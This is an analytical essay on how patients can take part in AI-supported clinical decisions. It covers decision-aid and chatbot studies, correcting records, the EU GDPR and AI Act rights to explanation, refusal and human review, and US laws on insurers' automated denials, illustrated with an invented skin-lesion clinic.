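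*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems as a Patient-Power-Up* (Parsons, Adams and Engelberts, 2025) describes a case in which reasoning with the patient could change the treatment completely. Research on frail older patients with a broken hip and little time left found that those who had only pain relief and comfort care reported similar quality of life and satisfaction to those who had an operation, which usually seems the logical choice. Parsons and colleagues want software to act as a scaffold for the patient's own thinking, an idea they take from the philosopher Joel Anderson. A person can rely on doctors, relatives or a program and still make her own decision, provided that she engages with the reasons and the result feels like hers. They warn that software undermines the patient's own thinking when it presents one option as inherently superior.

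The skin-lesion software doesn't rank treatments, and the patient and dermatologist can't change its threshold for flagging a lesion during the consultation. The patient can still decide how to respond to a flag, so the dermatologist has to explain what it means before asking what he wants to do.

### Trials of decision aids and preparation tools

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or program that explains a patient's options and helps her compare them. Jayakumar and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial of a decision aid that used AI, with 129 patients considering a knee replacement for advanced arthritis. One group received educational material. The other also answered questions about their preferences and saw an AI's estimate of how well each of them would do after surgery. The second group scored about 20 percentage points higher on a measure of decision quality, and 12% of them rated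 the sharing of the decision below the median, compared with 47% of the first group. The second group also had slightly better knee function some months later.

These are good results for a small trial in one clinic, but the trial can't show whether the AI produced them. Most of the benefit might have come from the questions about preferences, which a hospital could put on a sheet of paper. Comparing the full aid with the same aid minus the AI's estimate would show whether the estimate made a difference.

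Newer research has tested chatbots that help patients prepare for appointments. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google randomly assigned American adults with an upcoming appointment to one of two chatbots that ran on the same language model. The control chatbot had only minimal instructions, while the other followed a set sequence in which it asked about the patient's situation, explained what to expect, suggested questions for the doctor and wrote a summary. The analysis covered 802 people.

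Of those who answered the survey afterwards, 73.8% felt prepared after using the structured chatbot and 57.0% after the plain one. The shares who felt confident that they knew what to ask were 81.4% and 67.1%. Clinicians who didn't know which chatbot they were reading judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of the structured conversations and 50.6% of the plain ones. They found both kinds about equally safe.

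Helping patients prepare questions is useful, because a shy patient who arrives with three good ones is much easier to reason with. But Tan and colleagues compared one chatbot with another, so the study doesn't show how either compares with a printed list of questions or with no aid at all. The follow-up survey two weeks later drew responses for only 95 conversations, so it provides little information about what happened in the appointments. Patients' ratings also did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings. Feeling prepared seems to differ from being well prepared, so a hospital that offers such a tool should measure both.

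### Patients who check their own records

Patients can also correct the data before the software uses it. Bell and colleagues (2020) surveyed American patients who had read their doctors' notes. About one in five reported finding a mistake, and around two in five of those considered it serious. The researchers didn't check these reports against what had happened, so some may have been disagreements rather than mistakes. But wrong diagnoses and wrong medical histories were among the most common serious complaints, and patients are well placed to notice when their history lists an operation they never had.

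In the United States, patients can read their records online free of charge, a right that *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, 2025) traces to the 21st Century Cures Act. Errors in these records have already caused trouble for patients. A pet's medicines contributed to one woman's opioid-risk score, and Jose Saucedo's record stated that he had given consent, which he says he never did.

AI-drafted notes need this check more than most, because the doctor may sign them after a quick look and other software may then use them. For example, a recording tool might turn "my sister had melanoma" into "patient had melanoma". The dermatologist might miss the error because the sentence is plausible, but the patient would notice it immediately if somebody showed her the note.

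A hospital could send patients a short list of the facts that a program will use and ask them to correct it before the appointment. Patients who don't read well or have no internet access could go through the list with a nurse. Staff must then run the program again after correcting the record, because otherwise the old score remains and the error still affects the patient's care. An auditor can check for this by picking twenty corrected records and seeing whether each score is dated later than the correction.

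### Patients who bring a chatbot's opinion

Many patients now consult an AI of their own before an appointment. Tan and colleagues cite polling in which one in four American adults used AI for health advice, and about six in ten of those used it to prepare for seeing a clinician. That would be roughly 15% of all adults.

Using chatbots to work through a medical problem can go very well. Hugo de O. Campos, a patient advocate, describes how his elderly father developed a severe itchy rash when the first available dermatology appointment was months away. Campos gave several chatbots his father's notes, blood results and photographs of the rash, and they suggested a link with his father's chronic kidney disease. He compared their answers, checked them online and with medical professionals by email, and drew up a plan of diet, moisturiser and steroid cream. The rash improved markedly within ten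 days, sparing his father months of itching while he waited for the appointment. One success doesn't show how often this works, and few families have Campos's experience with these tools.

Doctors sometimes fear losing the trust of patients who consult chatbots. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) found some evidence against this in China. They interviewed 48 people who had used AI to interpret symptoms, many of whom said it helped them ask questions and follow the doctor's reasoning. In a survey of 546 others, people who rated the AI's help more highly also reported taking a more active part in consultations. Those who said that AI helped them confirm or understand a diagnosis tended to trust their physicians slightly more. The survey results all come from one questionnaire, so they can't show that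 the chatbot caused these differences, and trusting people may simply rate both AI and their physicians more highly.

It is harder to say whether patients can use a chatbot to check medical advice, and the best experiment on this is discouraging. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, terrible headache. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever sources they normally would, mostly internet searches.

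Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group, and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Information got lost in both directions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the person's first message left out facts the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, but many participants didn't include it in their final answer. On average a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. One participant was persuaded because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

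Those models date from 2024, and current ones know much more medicine. But the old models were already right about the conditions when they had all the facts, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. A newer model would help most if it asked better questions, and tests from 2026 suggest that many still don't ask enough. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on deciding how urgently patients needed care. When they lacked information, they often recommended non-urgent care instead of asking for more details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended being seen within a day or two, instead of going to an emergency department, in more than half of true emergencies. In borderline cases, it was also far more likely to change its advice, mostly towards less urgent care, if the scenario included a friend or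 relative who played the symptoms down.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) responds that some of the failures come from how researchers set up such tests. That may well be true, and the real error rate could be lower. None of these three papers repeats Bean and colleagues' study with members of the public, so they don't show whether people have become better at using chatbots. The Google study gives some grounds for optimism, because the same model did better when instructed to interview the patient first.

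This suggests that a dermatologist should treat a chatbot's opinion as a set of questions. She can ask the patient to show her both what he typed and the chatbot's answer, and look for anything important he left out. If there are two or three suggestions to discuss, she can explain in a minute or two which she has ruled out and why. She should check any that hadn't occurred to her. She should also ask whether a chatbot told him not to worry, because a reassured patient is harder to notice than one who brings an alarming printout, and he may say nothing and skip the biopsy.

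The experiment also suggests that patients in general are poor at judging which of several diagnoses is right. They do know far more than anyone else about their own symptoms, such as when a headache started or what a mole looked like last summer. A hospital can reasonably ask patients for facts and priorities, but it probably can't count on them to catch the software's medical mistakes.

### How the conversation fails

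Lack of time is the most common excuse for not reasoning with the patient, and often a fair one. According to Tan and colleagues, American primary care visits usually last 15 to 20 minutes, and British and Japanese ones may last 10 minutes or less. If the six steps added five minutes for each of the 1,160 flagged patients, the invented hospital would need about 97 more hours of dermatologists' time a year, a fifth of the time they would need to read every photograph. A nurse could save some of that time by asking about changes and collecting old photographs beforehand. If there is time for only one step, it should probably be asking what the patient knows, because the answer may change the diagnosis.

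Some clinicians have the time but can't explain the output. In *The Deception of Certainty*, the ethicist Florian Funer (2022) argues that a doctor's expertise enables her to give advice, but she is entitled to give it only if the patient could examine her reasons. Statistics describe groups, and the patient may be an exception, so she has to explain why the figures apply to him. She can't do that if the software gives her no reasons. Others reply that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades with little idea of how it worked, and that a good record is reason enough. Funer accepts that accuracy is often sufficient, but not for some decisions, perhaps most.

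For a flagged mole, the program's good track record seems to be a sufficient reason as long as the dermatologist is honest about it. She can tell the patient, "I can't see what the program reacted to, but about one in six of its flags is cancer," and the patient can weigh that. She must not invent an irregular border to justify the flag. The same kind of answer would be much less acceptable for a decision to amputate a leg, where the patient could reasonably insist on hearing from someone who understood why amputation was recommended.

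Deference to the software is harder to detect, because the clinician may go through all six steps and still do whatever the software suggested, but it can show up in the records. On the figures above, 255 flagged patients a year would report a change in their mole and 905 would not. If both groups have biopsies at the same rate and after the same wait, the dermatologists are asking about changes but ignoring the answers. Their manager should find out whether they distrust what patients say or fear being blamed for departing from the software.

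Finally, some patients don't want the task. *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care* looks most closely at why. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues interviewed 21 patients from the heart and infectious disease clinics of a hospital in Basel, and 21 senior professionals who worked on medical AI in Switzerland and Germany. One patient said, "I don't feel intelligent enough to judge it." Many of the patients used smartphones or smartwatches every day, but several thought AI was for younger or cleverer people, and some doubted that even a doctor's explanation would help. Some of the professionals agreed, including one who said of patients, "I would keep them out of this."

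The interviews took place between 2021 and 2023, so most of these patients had probably never used a chatbot, and more people may feel able to discuss AI now. The study also shows that reluctance can come from never having been asked. When the interviewers asked how a hospital should introduce AI, one patient replied, "Is it my right to say?" and then said it was good that somebody wanted to know.

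A dermatologist can avoid much of the difficulty by asking the patient about the mole rather than about the AI. Nearly everyone can say whether a mole has changed or how they would feel about a scar, though few feel able to assess a neural network. If the patient would still rather leave the decision to her, she can make it after asking those two questions and telling him that he may change his mind.

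## Handling refusals, requests for explanation and demands for review

Some patients will make requests that a good conversation can't settle. At the invented skin-lesion hospital, one woman doesn't want a program to judge her photograph, and another wants to know exactly why it flagged her mole. A man due to have surgery on his face wants a second opinion. Another man has a letter saying that the software cleared his mole, but the mole has since bled and he wants a human to look at it. All four requests are reasonable, but the law supports them less than patients might expect, so the hospital has to decide how far to go beyond what the law requires.

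### The case for giving patients rights

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do and places duties on providers and deployers, but it gives very few rights to the people affected. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, accept that risk-based rules are necessary but argue that patients also need rights of their own, for four reasons.

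Rules reduce harm across a population without eliminating it, and they can't address the danger to a particular patient in a particular clinic. Regulators also assess a system before anyone knows how heavily doctors will rely on it or which skills they will lose. If regulators later change the standards for approval, the effect on any one patient is hard to predict. Whoever decides which risks are acceptable also decides for patients who might have chosen differently.

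The point about choice is hard to answer. A regulator who approves a program that misses one cancer in ten has accepted that risk on behalf of a patient whose mother died of melanoma and who would rather wait for a dermatologist. The point about predictability is weaker, because new rights have unpredictable effects too. If far more patients than expected asked for second opinions, everyone else would wait longer.

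Ploug, Holm and three colleagues restated the case in a 2025 commentary, which the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare* summarises. They want patients to be able to request an explanation, give or withdraw consent, and get a second opinion. They also want patients to be able to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data, such as a program searching people's social media posts for signs of depression.

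A right to human review does little for patients who never use it. Suppose that 5% of the 8,840 patients cleared by the invented hospital's software ask a human to check the result. If those 442 patients are typical of the whole group, they will include only one of the 20 people whose cancers were missed. If a regulator made the developer raise the software's sensitivity from 90% to 95%, it would catch ten more cancers, including some in patients who had never heard of their rights. Patients with worrying symptoms will probably ask for review more often than others, so reviews should find more of the missed cancers than this estimate suggests, but they are no substitute for accurate software.

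### GDPR Article 22, condition by condition

Article 22 of the GDPR is the closest thing in EU law to a right against AI decisions. It applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Van Kolfschooten applies these conditions to health care, using the EU Court of Justice's first ruling on the article, which concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company.

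In the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Van Kolfschooten thinks the ruling could also cover medical software that only advises, such as a program that judges whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial, even if a doctor makes the final selection.

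The word "solely" is harder to interpret. Read literally, it would exclude any decision with human involvement. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, reads it less strictly and counts human involvement only if it is meaningful, which requires a person competent to judge the decision and able to change it. Van Kolfschooten doubts whether decision support ever meets this condition, because nobody knows how much weight a given doctor puts on the software's advice. She doesn't think the SCHUFA ruling settles this, though its broad approach to "decision" suggests that the Court might interpret "solely" generously too.

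The remaining condition, a significant effect on the person, is usually easy to meet in medicine. A skin cancer diagnosis affects a patient's life whether it is right or wrong, and so does being cleared, because the patient loses her appointment with a dermatologist. But if a doctor makes the decision after seeing the software's output, the effect again depends on how closely the doctor follows that output. In the SCHUFA case, the Court relied on evidence that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

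Software that discharges patients on its own probably meets all three conditions. Article 22 then forbids the decision unless an exception applies. Because the photographs are health data, the hospital needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and includes safeguards. A hospital can often process data without consent, but it will usually need consent to let software decide alone, and a ticked box is not enough. Patients who consent can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

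The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law, including for patients whom DERM assesses. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". The Act relaxed the rules for many automated decisions but kept strict limits on those that use health data.

### How a clinician's involvement can remove the claim

Most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision. Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that human oversight, though meant to protect patients, can therefore also weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

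Suppose the invented hospital has two clinics, each with 8,840 cleared patients a year. In the north clinic, the software sends the letters itself. In the south clinic, a dermatologist approves each letter and changes 9 of them a year. Patients in the north can demand a human review. If patients in the south demand one, the hospital may reply that a human has already reviewed their case, although the dermatologist leaves 99.9% of the letters unchanged.

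A patient in the south clinic could argue that such a reviewer isn't meaningfully involved, because the dermatologist accepts the result in a share of cases even closer to "all cases" than the lenders in the SCHUFA case may have. But she would need to know how often the dermatologist changes the result, which only the hospital knows. A hospital could try to avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer who has eight seconds per photograph and counting on nobody asking for the figures.

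If the dermatologist instead overturned 40% of the clearances, as second readers at one NHS trust did, the decisions would be hers. Her patients would have no claim under Article 22, but they would still have rights under ordinary health law. Van Kolfschooten considers informed consent a much stronger right to information than anything in the GDPR, because courts have worked out what it requires, including information about alternatives, and hospitals have procedures for it. The hospital should offer explanation and review to patients at both clinics, so that its receptionists don't have to judge how meaningful a dermatologist's involvement was before handling a request.

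### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to EU data law. The change would let companies automate a decision that a contract requires even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seem to have had doubts too. Their first compromise text, which emerged in March 2026, left out the changes to the article, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

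The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with the Parliament come next. According to *Data Privacy Ranking*, by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes. For now, Article 22 applies as it stood when the Court decided the SCHUFA case, but a hospital should check the final text before printing new leaflets.

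Even the Commission's version would probably matter less to hospitals than to banks. It mainly loosens the exception for contracts, and a contract alone doesn't justify an automated decision based on health data.

### When a patient wants no AI

Ploug and Holm first defended a right to refuse AI in 2020, for three kinds of reason: physicians help patients to form and act on their own values, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and patients may have rational concerns about what AI will do to society. Their 2023 paper bases the right mainly on these social concerns. A patient might accept that an AI program assesses moles well and still not want a few technology companies to control medicine. Evidence of the program's accuracy doesn't address her objection, because she is acting as a citizen as well as a patient. Holm (2024) describes the right as one to receive "human only" care.

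Ploug and Holm would protect only concerns that are rational and rest on public reasons, meaning reasons that citizens with different outlooks could accept. This condition would be awkward to apply because a hospital would have to judge whether a patient's politics or religion was reasonable enough, and receptionists should not make that judgment. It is better to base the right to refuse on respect for patients' different ways of life and not ask them to justify a refusal.

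Ploug and Holm themselves point out that refusal has serious weaknesses as a protection against errors. A patient who refuses avoids the program's mistakes but does nothing to correct them, and she also gives up its benefits. As the software improves, refusing it will mean giving up more, and patients may start to accept it out of habit. For this reason Ploug and Holm also defend a right to choose a fully automated decision where it is likely to give a better result than one involving a human.

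EU law contains no explicit right to refuse medical AI. According to van Kolfschooten, patients can refuse an automated procedure such as robot surgery because they have a right to physical integrity, but this doesn't entitle them to treatment without AI. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* describes a proposed EU Charter for Digital Patients' Rights, which has no legal force. The charter would include a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions and a right to meaningful human contact.

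When a patient refuses, staff should first find out what she objects to. If she only minds the company keeping her photograph, the hospital may be able to have it deleted after the program analyses it. If she wants no AI at all, staff should tell her how long she will wait for a dermatologist, book the appointment and mark her record so that the program doesn't run. They should also tell her about AI elsewhere in her care, since a laboratory might use it to read her biopsy. Where a patient's rights end is a separate decision, needed when other patients' needs limit what the hospital can offer.

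If one in twenty of 10,000 patients a year refuses, their 500 fifteen-minute appointments take 125 hours. The hospital can check whether it honours refusals by searching the program's logs for those 500 patients' names, since any name it finds there means that someone overlooked a refusal.

### When a patient asks for an explanation

A patient needs an explanation to decide whether to accept, question or contest a result. Without one, she may face what Gerdes (2025) calls "double paternalism", in which the physician follows a recommendation without understanding it and the patient follows the physician. Ploug and Holm add that explaining a diagnosis is a moral act, because the doctor has to judge what the patient can take in, what she wants to know and how vulnerable she is. They expect software to diagnose better than doctors in some fields long before it can make those judgments.

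The GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the "logic involved", and lawyers disagreed for years about what this required. The EU Court of Justice settled much of the disagreement in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too poor. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

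This ruling would have helped the American woman whose pet's medicines contributed to her opioid-risk score, if she had lived in the EU and her doctors had relied heavily on the score. The hospital could have run the program again without the pet's medicines and told her how the score changed. The ruling is harder to apply to a photograph, which has no list of facts to change. Staff could take a second photograph in better light and see whether the program gives the same label, but this would test only one possible cause.

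The strongest criticism of a right to explanation is that the explanation may be false or useless. Ankolekar notes that current methods reconstruct how a program reached its result afterwards, and can give plausible accounts that don't match how it works. A heat map shows which part of an image affected the result, but not how. Many patients would struggle even with an accurate account, since between 22% and 58% of people in the EU report difficulty finding, understanding and using health information. More technical detail may only lead them to defer to the doctor.

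These problems mainly affect explanations of how the program works inside, which few patients need. Ankolekar would tell patients what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. Ploug and Holm, who want patients to be able to contest a result, would also cover what data the system used and how the work was divided between software and staff. For the woman with the flagged mole, the hospital could put all of this into one short letter:

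> The program compared a photograph of your mole with many others whose diagnoses were known, and labelled it suspicious. Of every 100 people who get this label, 15 or 16 have cancer. The program had no information about whether your mole has changed, and there is less evidence on how well it works for people with dark skin. Dr Novak then examined you and advised a biopsy because one edge is uneven. You could instead have the mole photographed again in three months, or ask another dermatologist to look at it.

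Dr Novak has to supply the sentence about herself, because a reason written for her in a standard letter would be made up. The GDPR normally allows a month to answer a request for personal information, but the letter should arrive before the biopsy. A member of staff can then phone a sample of patients and ask what the label meant and what else they could have done. If most can't say, the hospital needs to rewrite the letter.

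### Which health uses AI Act Article 86 covers

Article 86 of the AI Act contains a separate right to explanation, but writers on health care disagree about whether patients have it. Van Kolfschooten says the article explicitly excludes decisions made with AI medical devices. Ankolekar says the Act gives patients legal grounds to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations. The legal scholar Martin Ebers, quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, says the Act creates no duties to affected individuals such as patients.

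Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that a deployer makes using the output of a system listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't mention medical devices. Unlike GDPR Article 22, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so a clinician's involvement doesn't remove the right to an explanation.

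Annex III lists three main groups of uses in health care:

- deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential public services, including health care
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance
- classifying emergency calls, deciding which ambulances to send first, and triaging patients in emergency care

Most diagnostic software isn't on this list, because the Act classes it as high-risk separately, as a medical device that needs outside approval. Van Kolfschooten is therefore right about most medical devices, though "explicitly excludes" is too strong. A program that sorts patients in an emergency department could be both a medical device and an Annex III system, and its patients would then have the right. Ankolekar is right about the listed uses, but her opening example, software that flags a nodule on a lung scan, falls outside them.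 Ebers overlooks the few people whom Article 86 protects.

Article 86 probably doesn't cover the skin-lesion software. The Annex III entry on eligibility seems to concern entitlement to services rather than diagnosis, though a lawyer might argue that a public hospital uses the software to decide who is eligible to see a dermatologist. Even for emergency triage, patients probably can't make much use of Article 86 before 2 December 2027, when the Act's main duties for Annex III systems begin.

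### When a patient wants a second opinion

A second opinion is an assessment of a diagnosis or treatment plan by someone the first doctor's view hasn't influenced. Ploug and Holm argue that patients have a right to protect themselves against harm, and that AI will inevitably harm some of them. Unlike a patient who refuses AI, one who gets a second opinion can have an error corrected and still benefit from the software.

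They explain why AI in particular calls for this right. If a patient doubts a doctor's diagnosis, she can ask the doctor to think again, and he may notice his mistake. A program that doesn't change between readings will always give the same answer for the same data, so asking it again is pointless. Doctors who use the program may also have deferred to it or lost the skill to catch its errors.

Ploug and Holm suggest that the second opinion could come from another AI. It must be substantially independent of the first, or it might repeat the same mistake. They think patients might get a choice between a doctor and an AI, but that if AI becomes much better than doctors, it may be right to offer only the AI.

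Having a second program check cleared patients first could save dermatologists a good deal of time. Suppose this program also has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and its errors are independent of the first program's. Of the 442 cleared patients who ask for a check, it would flag about 45, probably including the one whose cancer was missed. Dermatologists would then examine about 45 people instead of 442.

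The calculation holds only if the two programs' errors are independent, and Ploug and Holm leave open how to establish that. Two companies may have trained their programs on the same public collections of photographs, which contain few pictures of dark skin. The hospital can test for shared errors by giving the second program 40 old photographs of cancers that the first one missed. An independent program with 90% sensitivity should catch about 36. If it catches only 20, the two programs miss many of the same cancers, and a reassuring second reading is much weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

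Some critics also doubt that another doctor's opinion would help. The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose that a second doctor must give an opinion whenever an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the doctor in charge. Pozzi and colleagues object that this can delay urgent treatment, such as for a clot in the lung, and that the second doctor may recommend a third course and leave everyone more uncertain. Delay matters much less when checking most moles, but the hospital should still decide beforehand what happens if the opinions differ, and tell the patient.

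Few laws address second opinions involving AI, and no EU law entitles patients to a second opinion from an AI. Ploug and Holm note that many health systems pay for a second opinion only in certain situations, and that in some countries insurers must offer to cover one for particular procedures.

When a patient requests a second opinion, the hospital should ask why. If she doubts that the AI program read the photograph of her skin correctly, an independent program or another dermatologist could check. If she thinks the program lacked a fact, such as recent bleeding, she needs a person, because a second program would lack that fact too. A man facing surgery on his face needs a second dermatologist who can examine him and discuss scars. The second dermatologist should see him before reading the first one's conclusion, so that the opinion is independent.

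### When a patient wants a human to review the result

Human review differs from a second opinion because the reviewer can change the decision. The man whose mole has bled wants the hospital to withdraw its letter and see him, not just to tell him what another expert thinks. When the Commission first proposed a rule on automated decisions, decades ago, it wanted to let people influence decisions about themselves and to stop officials from blaming the machine. Both reasons apply to a hospital that discharges patients by letter.

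Where Article 22 applies, a patient who has given explicit consent to an automated decision can demand human intervention. Van Kolfschooten finds this right weaker than it sounds, because the patient may give his point of view but nobody has to act on it, and a hospital might even settle his dispute with another automated process. The review also comes after the decision, which may be too late if an insulin pump has already given the wrong dose.

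The most damaging criticism of human review is that reviewers may just confirm what the software decided. They are prone to automation bias, may not understand the output, and may fear a lawsuit if they depart from it and turn out to be wrong. Review can then make a bad decision look more legitimate. This is a good reason to measure what reviewers do, but a patient with a bleeding mole, for example, should still have someone to call.

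The English NHS runs a service, unrelated to AI, that lets patients demand urgent review. Under Martha's Rule, named after a 13-year-old girl who died of sepsis after doctors failed to act on her family's concerns, patients and relatives in participating hospitals can call in a different clinical team. The service received nearly 5,000 calls between September 2024 and June 2025, including some from staff. About 240 of them, or one in twenty, led to potentially life-saving interventions, which shows that the reviews do more than confirm earlier decisions.

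The invented hospital could borrow several features of this service:

1. Put a telephone number in every letter that clears a patient, and let staff book a review without a doctor's permission.
2. Ask what has happened since the photograph, and see patients with bleeding or rapid growth within days.
3. Give the case to a dermatologist who didn't approve the first result, and who can reverse it without asking a manager.
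4. Pause anything irreversible, such as an operation, until the review is over.
5. Tell the patient the result, with an answer to the specific point he raised.

If 442 patients a year asked for a fifteen-minute review, dermatologists would spend about 110 hours on these reviews. Seeing everyone the software clears would take 2,210 hours. Review on request takes a twentieth of the time, but it leaves out anyone who doesn't ask.

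### Insurers' denials of care in the United States

Some American states require a clinician to make certain health insurance decisions, whether or not the patient asks. Insurers in the United States often have to approve treatment before they will pay for it, and many use software to process these requests. Under California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which has applied since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that. Any software an insurer uses in the process must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances and can't rely solely on data about groups.

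A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making adverse decisions, wholly or partly. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity and use independent judgement. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans use, also require a suitably qualified health professional to review such denials before the plan issues them.

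These laws let software approve care without a human but require a clinician to deny it. This makes sense because a wrong denial can deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. Automated skin clinics tend to do the reverse, in that a dermatologist sees the patients the software flags but nobody sees those it turns away. A hospital that followed California's approach would let the software refer patients to a dermatologist on its own but would require a clinician to discharge them.

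Requiring a doctor to decide doesn't ensure that the doctor thinks about the case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 claim denials in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement directly addresses cursory review, but a regulator would need the insurer's time records to enforce it.

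Reviewing a denied request often changes the decision. The health policy organisation KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, wholly or in part. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of these denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. The appealed cases were probably stronger than the rest. Still, if a quarter of the other denials were wrong, about 700,000 requests were wrongly denied and never appealed. KFF's figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved, so they don't show that AI caused the errors.

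### A log of requests

A hospital can find out whether its own reviews change anything by keeping a log of every request. The log should record what the patient asked for and why, which version of the program was involved, who dealt with the request, how long it took, and whether the decision changed. Four entries at the invented hospital might look like this:

| Request | What the patient said | What the hospital did | Days taken | Did the decision change? |
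|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Doesn't want a company's program to judge her | A dermatologist saw her and the program didn't run | 41 | No decision yet to change |
| Explanation | Wants to know why the program flagged her mole | Sent a letter with Dr Novak's reason and telephoned to check that it was clear | 6 | No, she went ahead with the biopsy |
| Second opinion | Fears a scar on his face | Another dermatologist examined him before reading the first opinion | 16 | Yes, they agreed to photograph the mole again in three months |
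| Human review | The cleared mole has bled | A dermatologist saw him and took a biopsy | 4 | Yes, the biopsy found melanoma |

The hospital should check each patient's outcome a year later, including those whose decisions didn't change. Counting only how many decisions changed would reward reviewers who reverse results at random. For example, if a man postpones surgery after a second opinion and turns out to have cancer, the second opinion changed the decision for the worse.

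A year in which no review changes a decision should worry a manager, but it may be chance if few patients asked for one. Suppose that 60% of the people with a missed cancer notice a change in their mole, compared with 15% of the healthy people whom the software clears. Then 1,335 cleared patients a year notice a change, and 12 of them have cancer. If 300 of these patients ask for a review, two or three of them should have cancer. There is about a 7% chance that none of the 300 does, in which case even reviewers who catch every cancer would find none that year. Over two years and 600 reviews, that chance falls below half a percent, so finding no cancers would be strong evidence that the reviewers are missing them.

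The log should also show which groups of patients make few requests. If people with dark skin are 20% of the cleared patients but make only 2% of the requests, the patients on whom the software is least tested are rarely using the telephone number in the letter. The hospital could call some of them and ask about their moles.

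## Deciding where patients' rights end

The hospital granted all four requests in that log, but it won't always be able to. At a clinic with only one dermatologist, the woman who didn't want a program to judge her mole might have waited six months instead of 41 days. The clinic would have to decide whether it owed her a prompt human assessment or only had to keep her photograph out of the program.

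### Refusing treatment and demanding it

Under medical law, an adult who is capable of deciding may refuse any treatment for any reason, even a bad one, with a few exceptions such as compulsory psychiatric care. But she generally can't insist on a particular treatment. In 2005 the English Court of Appeal rejected a broader claim by Leslie Burke, a man with a degenerative brain disease, and held that patients cannot make doctors give treatment that the doctors think is not clinically indicated. Ignoring a refusal interferes with the patient's body, whereas turning down a demand usually doesn't, and granting the demand would take time and money that other patients also need.

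Whether "no AI" is a refusal or a demand depends on what the AI does. A patient who won't let a robot operate on her is refusing an intervention on her body. It is harder to say this of a patient who objects to software reading a slide of her tissue, because the tissue has already left her body and someone or something still has to read the slide.

Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, discussed such a case with 31 people, including pathologists, software developers, lawyers and patient representatives. In the test, a patient swallows a sponge on a string, which collects cells from her gullet, and software looks for changes that can lead to cancer. She can refuse to swallow the sponge. Redrup Hill and colleagues find it less clear whether she can take the test but forbid the software to read her slides, though they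 see no reason why her right to refuse shouldn't extend that far. However, English common law gives her no right to have a pathologist read the slides instead. Data protection law might help if the software decided alone. Otherwise, she may keep the software from reading her slides but get no diagnosis.

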